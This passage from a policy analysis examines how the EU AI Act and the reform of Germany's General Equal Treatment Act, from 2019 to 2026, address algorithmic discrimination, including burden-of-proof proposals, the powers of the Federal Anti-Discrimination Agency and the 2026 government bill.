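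The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, which could exclude the invented hiring tool and a simple points-based credit score. Orwat's study includes such software because it can also discriminate. Private rental housing is not among the Act's high-risk fields. High-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are also exempt. According to the European Parliament and Council of the EU, new copies of the same model can be exempt too, if the design does not change significantly. A private employer might therefore keep using an old hiring tool after December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

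The amendments also make it easier to look for discrimination. Testing a system for ethnic bias may require data on ethnic origin, and the GDPR restricts the use of that data. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data for this purpose under strict conditions. The amendments extend this permission to the companies that use such systems and to providers and users of other AI systems.

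### Bans, risk levels and human dignity

In the 2019 study, Orwat also proposes that rules become stricter as the risk to people grows, up to outright bans. He mentions San Francisco's ban on facial recognition systems but does not list the decisions that German law should ban. He is most concerned about decisions that strongly affect human dignity and personal development, such as those on imprisonment, housing, jobs, education and credit.

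Sorting people by group data saves the cost of examining each case. Orwat objects that private companies keep the savings, while the people they misjudge bear the harm. Because data and software are now cheap, companies may sort people this way even when they could assess them individually at reasonable cost. Orwat acknowledges that individual assessment can be expensive, intrude on privacy or stigmatise people.

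Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, examine the AI Act's use of risk levels. They focus mainly on who decides what counts as an acceptable risk to a fundamental right, which involves choosing a measure of fairness, deciding how much inequality is tolerable and weighing it against other aims. Under the Act, companies and standards organisations make many of these choices, and most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. The researchers fear that such choices lack democratic legitimacy and call for political processes and scientific debate to settle them.

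A system that meets the relevant harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act's requirements, so if a standard adopted one measure of equal treatment, companies would have a strong reason to use it. Europe's standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research.

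Existing equality law cannot easily fill the gap. Whether unequal treatment is justified under the AGG depends on its purpose and the alternatives, so the same model might be lawful in one setting and discriminatory in another. Orwat and colleagues see this as a particular difficulty for general-purpose AI, which companies can adapt to many uses.

The researchers also argue from human dignity, which German constitutional law protects by forbidding the treatment of people as mere objects. A fully automated decision usually judges someone by numbers derived from groups and ignores anything else about their situation. The researchers acknowledge that human decision-makers also reduce people to numbers, but humans can consider further information and give reasons. They think Article 22 gives too little protection, because its exceptions make it more a set of conditions for automated decisions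 than a general ban. They want the law to define in advance when such decisions are forbidden. This could be when the company cannot explain the criteria and their weights, or when the decision concerns something essential for a decent life. ITAS's *Risks of discrimination by algorithms* lists a 2024 book chapter by Orwat on algorithmic discrimination from the perspective of human dignity.

In *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski makes the related criticism that risk regulation tends to improve technology without addressing whether anyone should use it. This applies more to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which set conditions for using AI in hiring or lending, than to its bans.

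There is still a good case for the risk-based approach. It lets authorities concentrate their limited staff on the most harmful uses and spares harmless software the cost of compliance. More importantly, it requires companies to check their systems before anyone complains. This is useful against discrimination that victims cannot see, and Orwat and colleagues give the difficulty of detecting harm afterwards as a main reason for prevention. Banning automated decisions on all essential goods, by contrast, would remove fast, cheap services that some people value, and human decisions could be just as biased.

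Critics disagree on whether the AI Act is too strict or too weak. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly provided more time. ECNL, a civil society organisation, argues in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that the original Act is too weak and that the amendments reduce protection further. Neither side has much experience with the high-risk rules to draw on, because the main duties do not yet apply.

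## The proposals in the reform of the General Equal Treatment Act, 2019 to 2026

The AI Act does not amend the General Equal Treatment Act, so the Bundestag would have to amend it to give associations a right of action or the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency wider powers. The government's 2026 bill strengthens the Agency in some respects but contains no provision on algorithms. Citations and commissions show that Orwat's study had some influence on the debate. Similar later proposals are weaker evidence of its influence, because many of the demands are older than the study.

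### The 2023 legal opinion

The Agency funded Orwat's study and published a fact sheet on it. In 2020 Orwat and Alma Kolleck wrote a report on algorithmic discrimination for the Bundestag's technology-assessment office. Members of parliament therefore had early access to Orwat's work, though this does not prove that they used it.

The clearest trace of Orwat's study is in a legal opinion that the Agency commissioned from two law professors, *The General Equal Treatment Act and protection against discrimination* (Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh 2023). It cites Orwat on how algorithms work and on their potential to discriminate, and again on the right of action for associations, next to the older evaluation by Berghahn and colleagues. For its main proposal on section 22, however, it refers to the legal scholar Grünberger and the Third Gender Equality Report, an expert assessment for the federal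 government.

That proposal would make it much easier to shift the burden of proof. In employment cases, courts have accepted evidence such as a discriminatory job advertisement, but decisions by software seldom leave such evidence. Under the proposal, claimants would only have to prove that the company used an algorithmic decision system. The company would then have to prove that it had not discriminated. Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh argue that the company should bear the risk that nobody understands the result, because it chose the system and can document it.

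Under the proposed reading of section 22, the woman in the hiring example would no longer need the pass rates or the rule on career gaps, but she would still have to know that software was involved. The professors therefore suggest a duty to tell people when such software is used. Orwat doubted that such a label would help, but under this reading it would give claimants the only fact they need.

The proposal would also affect many harmless systems. It covers software that merely supports a human decision, so an employer who used a simple ranking tool might have to prove that it did not discriminate, while one who rejected applicants by hand would not. To soften this, the professors discuss letting a company first rely on a certificate from an independent body showing that its system meets good standards. The full burden of proof would fall on the company only if it had no certificate or the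 claimant rebutted it. They note that nobody has yet settled the requirements for such certificates, and that the certificates would carry their own risks.

In their summary, the professors describe this as a change in how courts interpret section 22. A court could therefore adopt it without new legislation, but an amendment would be more reliable because the court would have to stretch the wording. Section 22 requires facts that suggest discrimination, and the use of software suggests discrimination only if such systems discriminate often.

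### Naming algorithmic systems in the AGG

The professors also want the AGG's definition of indirect discrimination to mention algorithmic systems. The definition covers neutral provisions, criteria and procedures, but it is unclear whether "procedures" includes software, since the legislator may have meant formal legal procedures. They concede that a technical term could create new ambiguities as the technology changes, but accept that risk for the sake of clarity.

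An explicit mention would probably bring little benefit. The professors themselves regard the AGG as technology-neutral. In the hiring example, the rule on career gaps is already a neutral criterion, so the woman's difficulty is with proving what happened, not with the definition. An explicit mention might help more with a complex model in which no single criterion explains the result.

A bolder recommendation is to add "relationships" to the list of protected characteristics. This would cover people whom a system treats worse because of a statistical link to others. The professors give the example of an American tool for predicting reoffending that took account of crime and drug use among a person's family, friends and neighbours. The new characteristic could also have covered the solvent residents whom the Belgian energy supplier EDF Luminus turned away because of their neighbours' payment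 record, without requiring them to show that their postcode was a proxy for ethnic origin.

Orwat had suggested reviewing the list of protected characteristics for specific additions, such as health or political opinion. The characteristic "relationships" would be far broader. It could cover most credit scores, because almost every statistical forecast about a person is based on how similar people have behaved. Companies could still try to justify their methods, but courts would have to examine many more of them.

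The opinion also proposes extending the AGG to consumer contracts whose terms depend on scoring or profiling. Developers and service providers would become responsible too, because an employer or a bank often does not build the system it uses. A company seeking to justify indirect discrimination would also have to show how prone its system is to discriminate, and could justify a disadvantage more easily if the system was less prone. Most lawyers think the defendant must prove the justification under current law, but others think the claimant must disprove it.

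### The Agency and the right to sue

Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh recommend giving the Agency rights to information and investigation, its own right to sue and an independent conciliation body. The right to sue goes further than Orwat's list of proposals. They also recommend allowing anti-discrimination associations to assert victims' claims. They consider collective suits particularly useful against "victimless discrimination", meaning cases where software discriminates indirectly and the people affected do not notice.

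German law already allows associations to sue in fields such as consumer protection, the environment and disability, but it does not give public authorities the same right in these fields. Critics object that the state would take sides in a private dispute if the Agency sued a company. They argue that the defendant would have to face a specialised public body without comparable support of its own, and that victims of discrimination would receive help that victims of other civil wrongs do not. The objection does not apply to suits by private associations.

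EU law has since weakened the objection to the Agency bringing lawsuits, but it has not settled the constitutional question. Directives 2024/1499 and 2024/1500 set standards for equality bodies. In 2018 the European Commission had only recommended such standards, with limited effect. The two directives have largely the same content but cover different fields of equality law. Member states had until 19 June 2026 to implement them.

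Under the directives, equality bodies must be able to offer alternative dispute resolution and to investigate complaints with effective access to information and documents. They must also be able to give at least a non-binding opinion on whether discrimination occurred. In court, each member state must allow its equality body at least one of three roles: suing on a victim's behalf, supporting a victim, or suing in its own name in the public interest.

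### What the government bill changes

The federal government's bill of 1 June 2026, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2026), would double the time for asserting a claim to four months, because victims often need time to come to terms with what happened and may be reluctant to make it public. It leaves section 22 as it is and gives associations no right of action.

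The main innovation is a conciliation body within the Agency. Anyone who feels discriminated against could apply free of charge, and an application forwarded to the other side in time would count as asserting the claim. The conciliators would have to be qualified to serve as judges. If the two sides did not settle, a conciliator would issue a non-binding proposal with findings of fact and a legal assessment. The government expects about 480 applications a year and estimates that the Agency's new tasks will cost roughly an extra 927,000 euros annually.

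If conciliators find discrimination, they must propose measures to stop it from happening again, which could protect people besides the victim. In the hiring example, they might propose that the employer drop the rule on career gaps. The employer could reject the proposal, though, and the woman would then have to go to court.

Conciliators could also ask the employer for documents, but the bill sets no penalty for refusing. If the employer did not cooperate, the conciliator would apply section 22 to the available evidence. The woman's rejection email would probably not be enough to shift the burden of proof. Conciliators would therefore have weaker access to records than Orwat proposed for the Agency.

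For court proceedings, the government chose the second of the three roles in the directives. The Agency could speak for victims at the hearing if they agreed, but it could not become a party or act for them outside the hearing. It could choose its cases, for instance those that mattered to many people, but would have to decline any in which it saw no signs of discrimination. A court could also ask the Agency for a statement on a legal question of fundamental importance, but it could not submit one in a case where it was assisting the victim.

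One less prominent change in the bill could affect personalised prices. For most protected characteristics, the AGG's rules on private contracts mainly cover mass transactions, which companies typically conclude on comparable terms with many customers. If software gives every customer a different offer, it is doubtful whether the terms are comparable, although Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh think the law covers scoring. The bill would drop the mass-transaction requirement for sex discrimination in goods and services offered to the public. The government wants to use this change to settle a complaint that the European Commission has pursued against Germany since 2015, and does not mention pricing software in this context.

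The government also traces the rest of the bill to other sources. It attributes the longer time limit to demands from a UN committee against racial discrimination and from civil society, and to a package of measures the cabinet adopted in December 2020. The conciliation body and the Agency's role in court implement the directives, and an existing body in disability law served as the model for conciliation. According to the government, no lobbyists or commissioned third parties contributed substantially to the bill. None of this indicates that Orwat influenced the bill, even where it resembles the study's proposals.

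### The Bundesrat's request and the government's reply

The bill had its first reading on 11 June, alongside a motion by the party Die Linke (Hausding 2026, *Erste Lesung zur Novelle des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes*). The next day the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, asked for an examination of how to protect people effectively against algorithmic discrimination. It noted that the AGG does not define such discrimination and suggested looking at the easing of the burden of proof. Bundesregierung (2026) contains both the request and the government's reply.

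The Bundesrat cites the 2023 legal opinion, which cites Orwat. This indirect link is the closest documented one between his study and the legislative process. The opinion's recommendation on the burden of proof, however, relies on other authors.

In its reply, the government shares the aim but sees no need to change section 22 for now. It notes that the AGG forbids unjustified discrimination whether a person or an AI system causes it. Orwat agrees, so the dispute is about enforcement. The government also concedes that victims usually do not know how a system works and so cannot fully prove their case. It expects courts to solve this with an existing doctrine, the secondary burden of presentation. Under this doctrine, a party that alone knows the relevant facts may have to explain them if the other side cannot be expected to know them.

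The doctrine could make the employer in the hiring example reveal the rule on career gaps. But it would help only after the woman had sued, and it does not by itself shift the burden of proof. The government wants to wait for case law on algorithms, which will develop slowly if victims do not notice the discrimination or cannot afford a lawsuit. It also cites the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions, but many decisions fall outside that restriction. The government says it will keep examining whether further legislation is necessary and whether such legislation belongs in equality law.

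The Bundesrat also doubted that the conciliation body would satisfy the directives, since it could not enforce its requests for documents. If the other side refused to take part, conciliation would probably fail. The government replied that having one body meet three of the directives' requirements limits bureaucracy, and that a later regulation would settle the details. The bill allows this regulation to cover procedure, staffing, costs and activity reports but does not mention penalties. The Bundesrat therefore seems to have the better argument, since the directives require "effective" access to information.

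### A more ambitious alternative

Green members of the Bundestag proposed much more extensive changes in their motion *Gleiche Rechte für alle* (Tesfaiesus, Slawik and colleagues, 2026). The table compares the motion with the government's bill.

| Subject | Government bill | Greens' motion |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Four months | Twelve months from when victims know of the disadvantage and the facts supporting their claim |
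| Section 22 | Unchanged, but also applies in conciliation | Also makes the disadvantage itself easier to prove, and accepts tests and statistics as evidence |
| Algorithms | No provision | Names them in the definition of indirect discrimination and requires testing, documentation and impact assessments |
| Collective lawsuits | None | The Agency and associations can ask a court to declare a practice discriminatory |
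| Conciliation | The other side can refuse to take part | The other side must take part if there are concrete signs of discrimination |

Under the Greens' plan, anyone affected by an algorithmic decision could ask which data and factors decided the outcome and what risks of discrimination the system carried. The Agency and qualified associations would have the same right. The woman in the hiring example could learn about the rule on career gaps and use statistics to show whom it affects. Orwat wanted only the Agency to have access to companies' documentation, so the Greens' plan is more open to objections about trade secrets.

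Under the Greens' right of action, a declaration that the hiring tool discriminates would not in itself require the employer to stop using the tool, though it would help later claimants and put pressure on the employer.

The motion does not cite Orwat's study, although the study also covers documentation, audits and association lawsuits. The motion's wording on indirect discrimination and its plan to hold service providers responsible are closer to the 2023 legal opinion. The motion also refers to the Agency's demand for a time limit of at least twelve months that pauses during complaints and conciliation.

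### Reactions and the state of the bill

Supporters and critics largely agree that the bill is modest. The ministry for family affairs itself describes the changes as selective improvements in its *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes FAQ* (BMBFSFJ, 2026). The Social Democrats, who are part of the governing coalition, stress in *Wir stärken den Diskriminierungsschutz* (SPD-Fraktion, 2026) that the bill closes gaps and makes claims easier to assert.

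Several organisations had commented on the ministries' draft in the spring. In its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (2026), the national women's council, Deutscher Frauenrat, welcomed the revision after years of pressure but saw only isolated improvements. The German deaf association, Deutscher Gehörlosen-Bund, was more critical. In its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (2026), it agreed with other disability groups and the reform alliance AGG Reform Jetzt that the draft mainly carried out minimum EU requirements and was not a structural reform. The Greens think the bill fails to meet even those minimum requirements.

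The bill would also change little for businesses, whose representatives mostly want to keep the existing rules. The government expects only negligible costs for companies, which could avoid most of the new procedure by declining to take part. The objection that new rules would burden business applies more strongly to the 2023 proposal on section 22, which could make companies defend even harmless software, and to the Greens' broad duties to test and disclose.

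At its hearing on 5 October, the Bundestag's legal affairs committee considered the bill and Die Linke's motion to strengthen the Agency and extend protection against discrimination (Deutscher Bundestag, *Anhörung zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichstellungsgesetzes*, 2026). On 30 October, von Stosch judged that the draft only partly achieved its aim of protecting victims more effectively. The bill was then still before the Bundestag, more than four months after 19 June, when most of the Agency's new powers should have taken effect.
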